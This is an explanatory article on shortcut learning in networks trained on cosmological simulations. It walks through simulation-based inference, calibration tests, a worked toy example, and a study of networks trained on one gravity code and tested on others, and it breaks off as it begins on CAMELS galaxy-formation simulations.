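# Shortcut learning in networks trained on simulations: why learned summaries can fail on another simulator

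## How networks learn summaries from simulations, and two ways they fail elsewhere

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a neural network relies on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but not under other conditions, and neglects a cue that works in both. For example, an image classifier that identifies cows by the grass around them fails when shown a cow on a beach. The same failure can arise in sciences that train networks on simulated data. Cosmologists can't observe many universes with known parameters, so they use a simulator, a program that generates synthetic data for chosen parameter values, with random variation. They train a network to compress each simulated map or catalogue into a short list of numbers, called a summary, and infer the physical parameters from that summary. Particle physicists and geneticists use similar methods. Learned summaries often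 beat hand-designed statistics on new data from the same simulator.

A network trained on one simulator, the source, is usually applied to data from a different one or to real observations, either of which is called the target. Two simulators of the same process can differ in resolution, numerical method and the physics they include, and the network may have come to depend on any of these details. *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (Aubourg, Avestruz and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on the analysis of a large new sky survey, lists robustness to such changes among the conditions for machine learning to be useful in precision cosmology.

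### Simulation-based inference

Suppose someone throws a ball at an unknown angle and a bystander records how far it flies. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, a practical guide to the method, use this as their introductory problem. The force of the throw is always the same, but a varying tailwind and errors of measurement add randomness. The bystander wants the posterior, the probability distribution over angles given the distance. Bayes' theorem gives it, up to a constant, as the prior times the likelihood. The prior expresses what one believed about the angle before the throw, and the likelihood is the probability of the recorded distance at each angle. For a realistic simulator with thousands of random quantities inside it, the likelihood is usually out of reach. Running the program at a chosen angle nevertheless produces a random draw from it, and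 simulation-based inference needs only such draws. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a parameter value θ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at θ to obtain data x, and repeat both steps until there are thousands of pairs (θ, x).
3. Train a network on the pairs. Its first part, the encoder, turns x into a summary s. Its second part, the read-out, turns s into an estimate of θ or a posterior over θ.
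4. Apply the encoder and then the read-out to the observed data.

Deistler and colleagues needed 1,000 simulated throws for the ball. In a harder example, they ran 75,000 simulations to infer the masses of two merging black holes from a pair of detector recordings, each with 8,192 values. Most of the difficulty there is in the encoder's task, which is to find the few combinations of these roughly 16,000 numbers that depend on the masses.

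A simple read-out returns the mean and variance of a Gaussian. A more flexible one, such as a normalising flow (a network that bends a simple distribution into a complicated one), can represent a posterior with several peaks. In both cases the read-out assigns a probability density q(θ | s) to every parameter value, and training minimises −log q(θ | s) at the true θ, averaged over the simulated pairs. After training, computing the posterior for a new observation takes a single pass through the network and no further simulations. However, the network returns a posterior for any input of the right shape, including one that the source could never have produced.

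The encoder and the read-out can be built from different simulations. In *Low-cost neural summaries for cosmological inference*, Sáez-Casares, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) trained encoders on coarse simulations of cosmic structure that take little compute. They then fixed the encoders' weights and built the read-out from a smaller number of simulations that take more compute. Their read-out works in the opposite direction from the one above. An interpolator predicts the summary expected at each parameter value, and a Gaussian likelihood compares that prediction with the summary of the data.

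A scientist does not have to learn the encoder. The older practice is to use a fixed feature, a hand-designed statistic with no trained parts. The standard one in cosmology is the power spectrum, which measures the strength of a field's fluctuations at each spatial scale. Features can also be drawn at random. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026), in *Compressed Simulation-Based Inference*, proved that for a time-series model with p parameters, 2p + 1 random features are enough for the posterior to close in on the true value as the series grows, under certain regularity conditions. In four simulated examples, their method performed about as well as the best trained encoder they tried and needed less computing. The theorem concerns very long series and does not guarantee the tightest possible posterior from a short one. Each experiment also used only one simulator, so the results do not show how random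 features compare with trained ones on a target.

### What the training objective keeps

The simplest way to train an encoder is to have it output the parameters and to penalise the squared error, (s − θ)², averaged over the simulated pairs. If the encoder outputs c for all simulations that gave the same data x, their average squared error is the variance of θ among them plus the squared distance between c and their mean θ. The variance does not depend on c, so the best output is the mean. A network trained this way therefore approximates the posterior mean, but the loss does not require it to preserve the posterior's width or shape.

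How much information this loses depends on the problem. Without wind in the ball example, throws at 30 and 60 degrees land in the same place, as do any two angles equally far from 45 degrees. If the prior is also symmetric about 45 degrees, the posterior mean is 45 degrees whatever the distance. The summary is then constant and holds no information about the angle, even though the distance narrows the angle to two small ranges.

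The other common objective is to maximise the mutual information between the summary and the parameters,

I(s; θ) = E[log p(θ | s)] − E[log p(θ)],

where E denotes an average over the simulated pairs. This is the average gain in the log-probability of the true parameters that comes from knowing s. No summary can contain more information than the full data, and a summary that contains just as much is called sufficient: p(θ | s) equals p(θ | x), and the compression has cost nothing. In the ball example, a summary trained for mutual information would keep the distance.

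The true p(θ | s) is unknown, so the objective needs a substitute. *Likelihood-free inference with neural compression of DES SV weak lensing map statistics* (2020), which introduced the method to cosmology, uses the density q of a provisional read-out. The average of log q(θ | s) cannot exceed the average of log p(θ | s), so using q gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Training the encoder and the read-out together to minimise −log q raises this bound. More recently, *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2026) applies the method to maps from one of the largest completed galaxy surveys.

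In *Optimal Neural Summarisation for Full-Field Weak Lensing Cosmological Implicit Inference*, Lanzieri, Zeghal and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of objective matters. They used simulated maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the matter in front of them. They chose a simulator simple enough to let them sample the posterior given the full map directly, which gave them a reference. They then trained the same encoder architecture with each objective, discarded any provisional read-out, and fitted a new read-out to the frozen encoder. They fitted it separately because an accurate read-out is hard to train while the summary keeps changing.

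To compare the results one needs a measure of how tightly a posterior constrains the parameters. The posterior volume is

V = √(det C),

where C is the covariance matrix of the posterior. For one parameter it is the standard deviation, and for two it is proportional to the area of the error ellipse. Smaller is tighter. Lanzieri and colleagues report the inverse of this quantity, the figure of merit, for the density of cold dark matter and σ8, a measure of how strongly matter is clumped on a standard scale. The reference posterior scored 2,520. The summary trained for mutual information reached 2,526, the one trained on squared error 2,043, and the power spectrum 1,222. Squared error thus kept 81 per cent of the reference figure. A third objective, a Gaussian likelihood whose variance the network also predicts, should in theory yield the same posterior mean as squared error. It reached only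 1,882, which they put down to difficulties in training. All these figures come from a single simulated map, so the gap of a few units between the first two is noise, and the exact size of the other gaps would vary from map to map.

### Accuracy and calibration

Posterior volume says nothing about whether a posterior is in the right place. For point estimates the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(estimate − truth)² / Σ(truth − average truth)²,

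with the sums taken over many test cases. Perfect estimates give 1. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and estimates worse than that give a negative number, with no lower limit.

R² does not take the stated uncertainty into account. Calibration is how well that uncertainty matches how often the true value falls within it, and one can test it on simulations whose parameters are known. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, proposed a check based on ranks. One draws a true value from the prior, simulates data from it, and takes, say, 99 samples from the posterior that the method returns. The rank is the number of samples below the true value, from 0 to 99. If the posterior is exact, the true value and the samples come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely and the histogram of ranks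 over many repetitions is flat.

When the rank histogram isn't flat, its shape shows how the posteriors are wrong. If they are too narrow, the true value falls outside the samples too often and ranks pile up at both ends, in a ∪ shape. Posteriors that are too wide give a ∩ shape. A lopsided histogram indicates bias in the opposite direction, since posteriors that sit too low push the ranks up. Each parameter has its own histogram, so a posterior with the wrong correlations between parameters can still give flat histograms, as Deistler and colleagues point out.

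Coverage tests check all the parameters together. A posterior region with a stated probability of 68 per cent should contain the truth in 68 per cent of cases, and likewise for every other level. The region is usually the smallest one that holds the stated probability. On a plot of actual against stated coverage, a curve below the diagonal means that the posteriors are too narrow, and a curve above it means that they are too wide. Posteriors are often too narrow even when the simulator stays the same. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) found that every algorithm in its benchmark could produce overconfident posteriors. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which builds on that work, argues that posteriors that are too wide harm scientific reasoning much less than those that are too narrow.

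Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, devised a version of the coverage test that needs posterior samples but no densities. For each simulation, one picks a reference point in parameter space and records the fraction of posterior samples that lie closer to it than the true value does. If the posterior is exact, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Lemos and colleagues proved that the posterior is exact if coverage is correct for every way of placing the reference points, including placements that depend on the data.

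The diagonal rule is only a rough guide to the resulting curves. *A Simulation Based Inference Approach to Modelling of Type Ia Supernova Populations* (2026) uses the rule to interpret them, but an unbiased posterior that is too narrow can raise the curve at low levels and lower it at high ones. This happens because the true value tends to lie either closer to the reference point than nearly all the samples or farther away than nearly all of them.

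A read-out can be well calibrated without having learned anything from the data. If it always returns the prior, its smallest credible regions have perfect coverage, as Lemos and colleagues show, because the true values in the test are drawn from the prior. Its rank histograms are flat for the same reason. Only a measure such as posterior volume can reveal this loss of information. Talts and colleagues also state that their own method checks the computation under the assumed model and cannot show that the model is right. A network that passes on simulations from the source has therefore not been tested on the target.

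### Biased answers and lost information

A small example separates the two ways in which a learned summary can fail there. A source produces two numbers for each value of a single parameter θ:

x1 = θ + noise of variance 1

x2 = θ + noise of variance 0.01

The two noises are independent, and the prior on θ is broad and flat. If the network has to compress the pair to one number, the best it can do is to weight each by the inverse of its noise variance:

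s = (x1 + 100·x2) / 101

Fisher information measures how precisely θ can be estimated from a number like this. Here it is the square of the rate at which the number's mean changes with θ, divided by the variance of its noise. Its inverse is the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. The Fisher information is 1 for x1 alone and 101 for s, which equals the information in the full pair. Minimizing squared error and maximizing mutual information both lead to s or a rescaling of it, and s is sufficient for θ.

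If the target produces x1 as before but x2 is pure noise, still with variance 0.01, the mean of s falls to θ/101. Its variance is still (1 + 100² × 0.01)/101² = 1/101.

If the read-out is unchanged, it interprets s as it did in training. For a true θ of 5 it returns about 0.05, with a stated standard deviation of 0.1, so it misses the truth by about fifty standard deviations. In this first kind of failure, the answers are biased and the stated uncertainty does not reflect the bias. *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-Body Simulations* (Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) reports errors when a network trained on one gravity code is applied to another, and these are examples of this failure.

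Someone who has simulations from the target can refit the read-out while leaving the encoder frozen. The new read-out multiplies s by 101, which removes the bias but also multiplies the noise by 101. The Fisher information of s in the target is (1/101)² divided by 1/101, or 1/101, whereas x1 alone still has 1. The refitted answers are right on average and their stated uncertainties are correct, but their standard deviation is about 10 where 1 was attainable. This second failure is a loss of information, and no read-out can undo it, because the encoder has already combined x1 with a number that is only noise in the target and given that number 100 times the weight.

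| Data and summary | Fisher information about θ | Smallest standard deviation of an unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Source, s | 101 | 0.1 |
| Target, s | 1/101 | 10 |
| Target, x1 alone | 1 | 1 |
| Target, x1 and x2 both kept | 1 | 1 |

The measures defined above respond differently to the two failures. The old read-out fails a coverage test on target simulations with known θ. The refitted read-out passes, and its failure shows up instead in the posterior volume, which is ten times that of x1 alone. R² drops in both cases but does not distinguish between them. If the true values of θ scatter about zero with a standard deviation of 5, R² with the old read-out is above 0.999 in the source and 0.02 in the target. Refitting the read-out to allow for that scatter raises the target R² to 0.20, compared with 0.96 for x1 alone.

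In the last row of the table, a refitted read-out could have given x2 no weight and lost nothing if the encoder had passed on both numbers. But in the source, the second number is redundant once s is known, so no score computed on source data would have rewarded keeping it. A summary is sufficient only for a particular simulator, and training for mutual information ensures sufficiency only for the source.

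Sáez-Casares and colleagues make the same distinction for their cosmological summaries. An encoder trained on coarse simulations may constrain the parameters poorly when applied to finer ones, but it will not bias them as long as the likelihood is rebuilt from the finer simulations and is correct. The loss of precision can be large. The single network with the lowest error on the coarse simulations gave a posterior on the finer ones with about three times the volume of the posterior from the power spectrum.

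### When the cause is a shortcut

The term "shortcut learning" comes from outside the sciences that use simulators. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used it to group a scattered set of failures, and illustrated them with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network correctly sorted new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned position and ignored shape. The experimenters wanted it to sort by shape, but both rules fit the training pictures equally well. The architecture also mattered, since a convolutional network applies the same filter across the whole picture and could not have used position in this way.

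They also cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis reasonably well from that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on fresh data from the same distribution, but fails on data from a different one. This differs from overfitting, which shows up on fresh data from the same distribution. Robots trained in simulation often do worse in the real world, and Geirhos and colleagues suggest that this can be a case of shortcut learning, in which the robot adapts to specific details of the simulation. Varying the colours, textures and lighting during training, a practice called domain randomisation,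 helps to close the gap.

The 2020 account of shortcut learning concerns systems that users judge by the final answer. Later work on simulated data addresses a more specific question, because researchers can refit the read-out and examine the encoder separately. After refitting, a shortcut in the encoder may make the answers less informative without making them wrong. Taken literally, the 2020 definition covers any rule that works on the source and fails on the target, whatever the reason, so calling a failure a shortcut would not explain its cause.

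A stricter working test for a shortcut has three parts: the cue must predict the parameters in the source, its relation to the parameters must change in the target, and the network must have given little or no weight to another available cue that is valid in both. In the two-number example, x2 meets the test. It predicts θ in the source but is noise in the target, and the network gives a weight of only 1/101 to x1, which works in both. This weighting is the best possible for the source, so a shortcut in this sense need not come from a preference for easy cues or a lack of capacity.

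The third part is the hardest to establish for real networks because it requires showing which cue the network neglected. The most direct evidence is a fixed feature, or another network trained on the same source data, that constrains the parameters better on the target than the frozen summary does. Poor performance on the target is not enough.

### Other explanations for a failure

A target can supply inputs outside the range that the source covers. Deistler and colleagues give the example of a gust of wind stronger than any in the simulator, which carries the ball farther than any simulated throw. The network can then behave erratically and return a spurious posterior, instead of the nearest sensible answer or a very wide posterior. This can happen even when every cue keeps its meaning, because training never constrained the network's output for such inputs.

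The two-number example shows how to tell extrapolation apart from a shortcut, and why the two are easy to confuse. When the true θ is 5, the target gives x1 near 5 and x2 near 0. The two numbers differ by about 1 on average in the source, so such a pair is extremely rare there, and extrapolation could explain the failure. When the true θ is 1, the pair is near 1 and 0, which is ordinary in the source. The old read-out still returns 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about ten standard deviations from the truth. Extrapolation cannot explain this failure, because the input is typical of the source. Inspecting the summary s alone would not help in either case, because its values lie well inside the range seen in training.

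The parameters may also mean different things in the two simulators. For example, both may have a setting for the strength of exploding stars but apply it to different quantities. Suppose that the target in the example produces both numbers exactly as the source does, but labels each simulation with 2θ. The old read-out is then wrong by a factor of two in every case. The encoder does not cause this error, and a refitted read-out recovers all the information in the data. If this explanation is right, refitting removes the bias without losing information, and a fixed feature used with its own old read-out shows an equally strong bias.

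Finally, the two simulators may differ in real physics, so that the target contains less information for any method to find. Let x2 again be pure noise in the target, and let the noise in x1 also rise, to a variance of 100. The information in s drops from 101 to 1/200, but even the best possible summary of the target has only 1/100. The encoder accounts for a factor of two in the drop, and the target itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 10,000. Comparing the source and target scores cannot separate these contributions. Separating them requires a benchmark measured on the target, ideally a network trained there, or otherwise a fixed feature whose read-out has also been refitted.

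## A network trained on one gravity code and tested on others

In cosmology, these failures are easiest to isolate among simulators that solve the same equations. A gravity code, also called an N-body code, fills a box with particles that each stand for a huge lump of dark matter, and moves them under their mutual gravity from an early time to the present. It leaves out gas, stars and black holes, so if two gravity codes start from the same point, their results should differ only because of their numerical methods. Bayer and colleagues trained a network on maps from one such code, Gadget, and tested it on maps from several others. The choice of code matters in practice because the DESI galaxy survey makes heavy use of Abacus, while the Euclid space mission mostly uses PKDGrav3.

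Each simulation followed 256³ particles, about 17 million, in a box 25 Mpc/h on a side. (A megaparsec, Mpc, is about 3.3 million light years, and h, roughly 0.7, stands for the expansion rate of the universe.) Bayer and colleagues projected slices 5 Mpc/h thick onto maps of 256 by 256 pixels, each about 0.1 Mpc/h wide. They ran 1,000 Gadget simulations with different random starting points and different values of the parameters Ωm, the density of matter in the universe (0.1 to 0.5), and σ8 (0.6 to 1.0). They used 90 per cent of the simulations for training and the rest for validation and testing. The convolutional network returned a mean and a variance for each parameter.

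They ran about 50 test simulations with each of four other gravity codes (Abacus, CUBEP³M, PKDGrav3 and Ramses), over the same parameter ranges. They added 50 from IllustrisTNG, a simulator that also models gas, stars and black holes. They also ran a matched set, in which every gravity code started from the same initial conditions with Ωm = 0.3175 and σ8 = 0.834. Two other codes, Enzo and Gizmo, appear only in the matched set.

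### Fixed and adaptive resolution

Each particle in a simulation represents matter spread over a large region, so two particles that pass close together should not scatter like point masses. Codes therefore soften gravity, weakening it below a certain distance. Gadget's softening length is 1/40 of the average spacing between particles, or about 2.4 kpc/h (a kiloparsec, kpc, is a thousandth of a megaparsec), and is the same everywhere in the box. Abacus, CUBEP³M, PKDGrav3 and Gizmo calculate forces in different ways, but they also use a fixed softening length.

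Ramses and Enzo use adaptive mesh refinement. They solve for gravity on a grid and split any cell that collects enough matter into eight smaller ones. Ramses started with 256³ cells, one per particle on average, and split any cell containing more than eight particles' worth of mass. It split the smaller cells by the same rule, down to a width of about 1 kpc/h in the densest places. In voids, the large and nearly empty regions between clusters, the cells never split and stay about 98 kpc/h wide, forty times Gadget's softening length. The review *Large-scale dark matter simulations* (2021) treats mesh refinement as a built-in form of adaptive softening, because the refinement usually follows the local particle density.

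The difference is visible in the matched maps. Whole slices look alike, but when Bayer and colleagues zoomed in, they found that voids and filaments (the strands of matter that connect clusters) are smoother in Enzo and especially in Ramses. The density in Ramses differs from that in Gadget by around 10 per cent throughout these regions. Most of the fixed-resolution codes differ from Gadget by less than that, except in very small structures.

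### Results on the other codes

Gravity codes are usually compared by their power spectra, and those of the matched simulations agree within a few per cent at all scales. Schneider, Teyssier and colleagues (2015), in *Matter power spectrum and the challenge of percent accuracy*, had already compared Gadget, Ramses and PKDGrav3 in a much larger box. Their present-day spectra agreed to 1 per cent up to a wavenumber k of 1 h/Mpc and to 3 per cent up to 10 h/Mpc, where a larger k means a finer scale. On large scales the power is proportional to the square of σ8, so a 4 per cent difference in power corresponds to a difference of only about 2 per cent in σ8.

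The network's errors were much larger than that. On Gadget, Abacus, CUBEP³M and PKDGrav3, R² was close to 1, with a slightly larger error in σ8 on Abacus. On Ramses, the error exceeded 20 per cent for both parameters. The network always overestimated Ωm and underestimated σ8, by a roughly constant amount.

IllustrisTNG caused no more bias than Ramses did, although it includes physics that Gadget lacks. The network again underestimated σ8, but by an amount that varied with the strength of the simulated supernovae and black holes. It estimated Ωm well for many maps but was far off for others, mostly near the edges of the parameter range. Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025), in *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, found much the same when they trained on gravity-only maps and tested on IllustrisTNG. Estimates of Ωm remained accurate,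 while R² for σ8 fell close to zero. Lahiry and colleagues explain that supernovae and black holes suppress fluctuations on small scales, which resembles the effect of a lower σ8, so a network trained only on gravity underestimates it. Galaxy formation simulators also use different gravity codes, so Bayer and colleagues suggest that part of the known disagreement between them may come from how they treat gravity.

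CUBEP³M is a useful counterexample to the idea that any visible difference is dangerous. For two maps A and B, the cross-correlation coefficient is

r = P_AB / √(P_A · P_B),

where P_A and P_B are their power spectra and P_AB is the cross-power between them. It equals 1 when the structures sit in exactly the same places. Of all the codes, CUBEP³M had the lowest r with Gadget, yet the network's estimates on it were almost unbiased. Bayer and colleagues think that it forms the same structures in slightly shifted positions. A shift of that kind should do no harm, because every training simulation had its own random starting point and the position of a given cluster therefore said nothing about the parameters.

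### The search for the cause

Adaptive resolution seemed the likely cause, so Bayer and colleagues used the matched simulations to test it. They cut 15 slices from each box, five along each axis, and gave them to the network already trained on Gadget. The network did well overall on the fixed-resolution codes, but its estimates of Ωm were too high and those of σ8 too low on both Ramses and Enzo, which use adaptive resolution. The failure is therefore not limited to Ramses.

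Bayer and colleagues then repeated the matched simulations at twice the particle resolution. The network was significantly biased on every code, including Gadget. The Gadget training and test maps came from the same program, with the same physics and method of calculating forces, so the change in resolution alone was enough to bias the network's results. They attribute this to the additional small clusters that form in the finer simulations, which were absent from the training maps.

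To test whether coarse cells in Ramses caused the bias, Bayer and colleagues reran the code with a rule that split any cell with more than two particles' worth of mass, instead of eight. The bias in Ωm disappeared, and the estimates of σ8 went from too low to too high, with a smaller error. This is good evidence that the refinement rule causes much of the bias, since nothing else about the code had changed. The new rule also produces finer cells inside filaments and clusters, so the result doesn't show that voids in particular are responsible. The finer rule isn't a remedy, because Bayer and colleagues consider it physically unjustified. They regard eight particles as about the minimum for the simulated matter to behave like a smooth fluid.

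The remedy they recommend is smoothing. They blurred the Gadget maps, retrained the network on them, and tested it on maps from other simulations blurred by the same amount. With no smoothing, the network failed on the finer Gadget simulation and on Ramses. Once the smoothing scale reached about six grid cells, or 0.6 Mpc/h, the bias had gone in both cases. (The paper describes the filter as a top-hat in one place and as a Gaussian in others, and one caption puts the threshold at five cells.)

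Results from Lahiry and colleagues help to explain why smoothing widens the error bars. They removed all fluctuations above a chosen wavenumber from IllustrisTNG maps and retrained a network at each cut. Accuracy rose steeply as they included finer scales, up to about k = 20 h/Mpc, and only slightly after that. Moving the cut from 50 to 10 h/Mpc lowered accuracy by about 10 per cent, which they consider a small loss in exchange for robustness. However, a Gaussian filter 0.6 Mpc/h wide removes much more than a cut at 10 h/Mpc. It halves the amplitude of fluctuations at k = 2 h/Mpc and leaves about 1 per cent of it at k = 5 h/Mpc, so it removes scales from which a network can still learn a good deal.

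Another weakness of the smoothing test is that it used the matched simulations, whose parameter values (Ωm = 0.3 and σ8 = 0.8) lie close to the middle of the training range. A network that had learned nothing would return the middle values with wide error bars, so it would look nearly unbiased. The smoothed maps certainly still contain information, but some of the improvement could come from estimates drifting towards the centre as the maps become less informative. A test on smoothed Ramses maps across the whole parameter range would show whether this happened.

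*Primordial non-Gaussianity* (2025) supports the general trade-off with different data. It trained a network on fast approximate simulations to measure a parameter that describes certain departures from randomness in the early universe, then tested the network on Quijote, a suite of full gravity simulations. The estimates were off by a constant amount. Including finer scales made them tighter on the fast simulations but less robust on Quijote. The inputs were power spectra and bispectra, which are designed by hand rather than learned, so hand-designed statistics don't prevent this kind of bias if they include scales where the simulators disagree.

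### Particles in voids

Bayer and colleagues suggest that the network may have relied on small structures inside voids. Fixed-resolution codes form these structures, which may be unphysical, while adaptive codes smooth them away. A convolutional network is sensitive to small-scale fluctuations, and where particles are sparse enough it might infer Ωm from the mass of a single particle or of the smallest clump. The researchers did not test this hypothesis directly.

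The arithmetic makes it plausible. Each particle's mass is the total mass in the box divided by the number of particles:

m = Ωm · ρc · V / N,

where ρc is the critical density (the density at which space is flat), V the volume of the box and N the number of particles. V and N are the same in every training simulation, so m is proportional to Ωm and rises fivefold as Ωm goes from 0.1 to 0.5. Anything in a map that reveals the mass of one particle also reveals Ωm. The relation comes entirely from how the simulation is set up and would be useless on the real sky.

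A leak of this kind nearly affected an earlier study of many of the same codes. Shao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2022), in *Robust field-level inference of cosmological parameters with dark matter halos*, trained networks on catalogues of halos, the dense clumps in which galaxies form. A catalogue that lists every halo above a fixed number of particles has a minimum halo mass proportional to Ωm. A network given the halo masses would have produced artificially tight estimates of Ωm, so Shao and colleagues left the masses out when inferring it. They also made 20 catalogues from each simulation, each with a random threshold between 100 and 700 particles, a form of domain randomisation that made the number of halos an unreliable cue. Networks trained on a single catalogue per simulation had failed on other codes. With random thresholds, the network recovered Ωm with an error of about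 6 per cent on all the gravity codes, including Ramses and Enzo, and even on four simulators with gas and stars.

For σ8, Shao and colleagues did use halo masses, and the network transferred to Ramses and Enzo, which form far fewer small halos than the other codes, only if every halo had at least about 300 particles. The network still worked at twice the resolution when they raised the minimum number of particles eightfold, which kept the minimum mass the same. The threshold thus served the same purpose as smoothing a map. When they also gave the network each halo's concentration and maximum rotation speed, the errors on Gadget fell below 3 per cent, but the network failed on the other gravity codes, again putting Ωm too high and σ8 too low. Both properties depend on the inner parts of halos, where the codes differ most, so voids can't be the only source of such failures.

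Other research confirms that particle simulations produce small structures that shouldn't exist. *Spurious Small-Scale Structure & Discreteness-Driven Relaxation in Cosmological Simulations* (2016) found that the finite number of particles affects the abundance of small structures in all such simulations. *Tidal adaptive softening and artificial fragmentation in cosmological simulations* (2025) describes how filaments can also break up into spurious clumps, like beads on a string. The problem is worst in models where dark matter has little real structure on small scales, so it may be milder in the standard model that Bayer and colleagues simulated.

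Evidence also suggests that networks draw on voids. Lahiry and colleagues calculated how much each pixel contributed to a network's estimate of Ωm and found the largest contributions in deep voids and in clusters. When they replaced all pixels above a density threshold with random values and retrained the network, it could learn almost everything about both parameters from regions with less than half the average density. But the sizes and shapes of voids also carry real information about cosmology, and the random pixels still mark where the clusters are. These results make the hypothesis more credible but do not show that a network uses the particles themselves. A more direct test would be to train on simulations with the number of particles varied at random, so that particle mass no longer revealed Ωm, and see whether the bias on Ramses shrank.

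### Whether this is a shortcut

The working test for a shortcut can be applied even if the void hypothesis is wrong, by treating the cue as all the fine structure that six cells of smoothing removes. Removing this structure makes the estimates less precise, so it does help predict the parameters in Gadget. Its relation to the parameters changes in Ramses, where the same Ωm and σ8 produce smoother maps. A network trained on smoothed Gadget maps gives unbiased answers on Ramses at the one pair of parameter values tested, so the Gadget maps also contain a coarser cue that appears to hold in both codes. The original network had access to that cue too, since an unsmoothed map contains everything in the smoothed version, but it still gave answers that were wrong by more than 20 per cent.

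This makes a shortcut the most likely explanation, but the third part of the test is incomplete because nobody refitted the read-out on Ramses with the encoder frozen. Since the bias was roughly constant, refitting might remove it with little loss of precision. The fine structure would then still be informative in Ramses, with only its calibration changed, and relying on the coarse cue instead would have had less advantage. The experiment therefore shows that the network's answers were biased, but provides little evidence about whether information was lost. It also lacks a comparison with a fixed feature, such as the power spectrum, using the same training and test simulations.

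A change in the meaning of the parameters cannot explain the failures, since Ωm and σ8 have the same definitions in every code. Extrapolation is harder to exclude. Bayer and colleagues attribute the failure at doubled resolution to small clusters that the network had never been trained on, which is a case of extrapolation. The bias on Ramses has a steady direction, which fits a misread cue better than erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but a network can also extrapolate in a consistent direction.

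### PQMass and harmless differences

To measure how different the codes' maps are before any network sees them, Bayer and colleagues used PQMass, one of several tests of whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution. Lemos, Sharief and colleagues (2024), in *PQMass*, introduced it to judge generative models. Each map counts as one point in a space with as many dimensions as the map has pixels. The test then works as follows:

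1. Pick some maps at random as reference points, half from each set, and remove them from the sets.
2. Assign each remaining map to its nearest reference point. This divides the space into regions, one around each reference point.
3. Count how many maps from each set fall in each region, and compare these counts with those expected if the two sets had the same distribution.

The comparison uses the chi-squared statistic

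χ² = Σ [(a − A)²/A + (b − B)²/B],

with the sum taken over regions. Here a and b are the counts from the two sets, and A and B are the expected counts, found by pooling both sets and dividing each region's total in proportion to the sizes of the sets. If the distributions are the same, χ² averages the number of regions minus one. Because an unlucky division of the space can hide a real difference, Lemos and colleagues recommend repeating the test with new reference points.

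Bayer and colleagues compared 50 simulations from each code with 500 from Gadget, using 50 regions and repeating the comparison 1,000 times. If the distributions are identical, the test statistic should average 49, with a standard deviation of about 10.

| Test simulations | Resolution of gravity | Network's estimates | Average χ² against Gadget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadget | Fixed | Unbiased | About 49 |
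| Abacus, CUBEP³M, PKDGrav3 | Fixed | Almost unbiased | About 64 |
| Ramses | Adaptive | Ωm high and σ8 low, errors above 20% | About 77 |
| IllustrisTNG | Fixed, with gas, stars and black holes | σ8 low, Ωm wrong for some maps | About 77 |

The network failed on the two simulators with the highest values. But it worked on Abacus, CUBEP³M and PKDGrav3, which PQMass also distinguished from Gadget. A detectable difference need not bias the answer, because the encoder reduces some 65,000 pixels to a few numbers and is insensitive to most of the ways maps can vary. If the two-number example of the previous section had a third number, x3, that was unrelated to θ in the source, the encoder would give it no weight. The target could then shift x3 by any amount without affecting the answer, though a test on all three numbers would detect the shift. Conversely, a difference too small for the test to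 detect can bias the answer if it lies in a direction to which the encoder is very sensitive.

If the distributions are identical, a single test gives a result of at least 64 about 7 per cent of the time, and at least 77 about 0.7 per cent of the time. Averaging over 1,000 repetitions gives a steadier figure, but the repetitions aren't independent because they all reuse the same 50 simulations. Fifty simulations are also few for 50 regions, and Lemos and colleagues warn that the test loses sensitivity as the number of regions approaches the number of samples. *Beyond χ²* (2026) handles both problems by averaging over many divisions of the space, then shuffling the labels of the two sets many times to see which averages arise by chance. *MIRA* (2026) describes the p-values from PQMass as too sensitive to the particular sample for ranking models, which is a reason not to read much into the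 exact gap between 64 and 77.

After smoothing by six cells, the χ² values for all the simulators, including Ramses and IllustrisTNG, closely matched those expected for identical distributions. Unlike the smoothing test of the network, this comparison covered the full range of parameters. Bayer and colleagues suggest computing PQMass at a series of smoothing scales to find the right amount of smoothing for a given pair of simulators. The method needs no retraining, but it will tend to smooth too much, since it also removes harmless differences. They propose setting a threshold for how large a difference is acceptable, and expect it to depend on which parameters one wants to infer.

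## Networks trained on one model of galaxy formation

Simulators that add gas, stars and black holes to gravity differ in their physics as well as their numerical methods. The main test bed for how networks handle these differences is CAMELS (Cosmology and Astrophysics with MachinE Learning Simulations), a project that has run thousands of small simulations with several models of galaxy formation. The simulations that use one model make up a suite, and the first three suites were IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid. Each suite has a core set of 1,000 simulations with different starting points. These vary Ωm and σ8 over the same ranges as in the gravity-code tests, along with four settings that control the strength of supernovae and black holes.

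### Recipes for stars and black holes

A CAMELS box usually has the same size and number of dark matter particles as the boxes in those tests, plus an equal number of gas elements. Each gas element has roughly 19 million times the mass of the Sun, so the simulation cannot represent individual stars or supernovae. The simulator uses approximate rules for when gas turns into stars and how much energy exploding stars and growing black holes return to the surrounding gas. This return of energy, known as feedback, matters for cosmology because it can push gas out of galaxies and smooth the distribution of matter.

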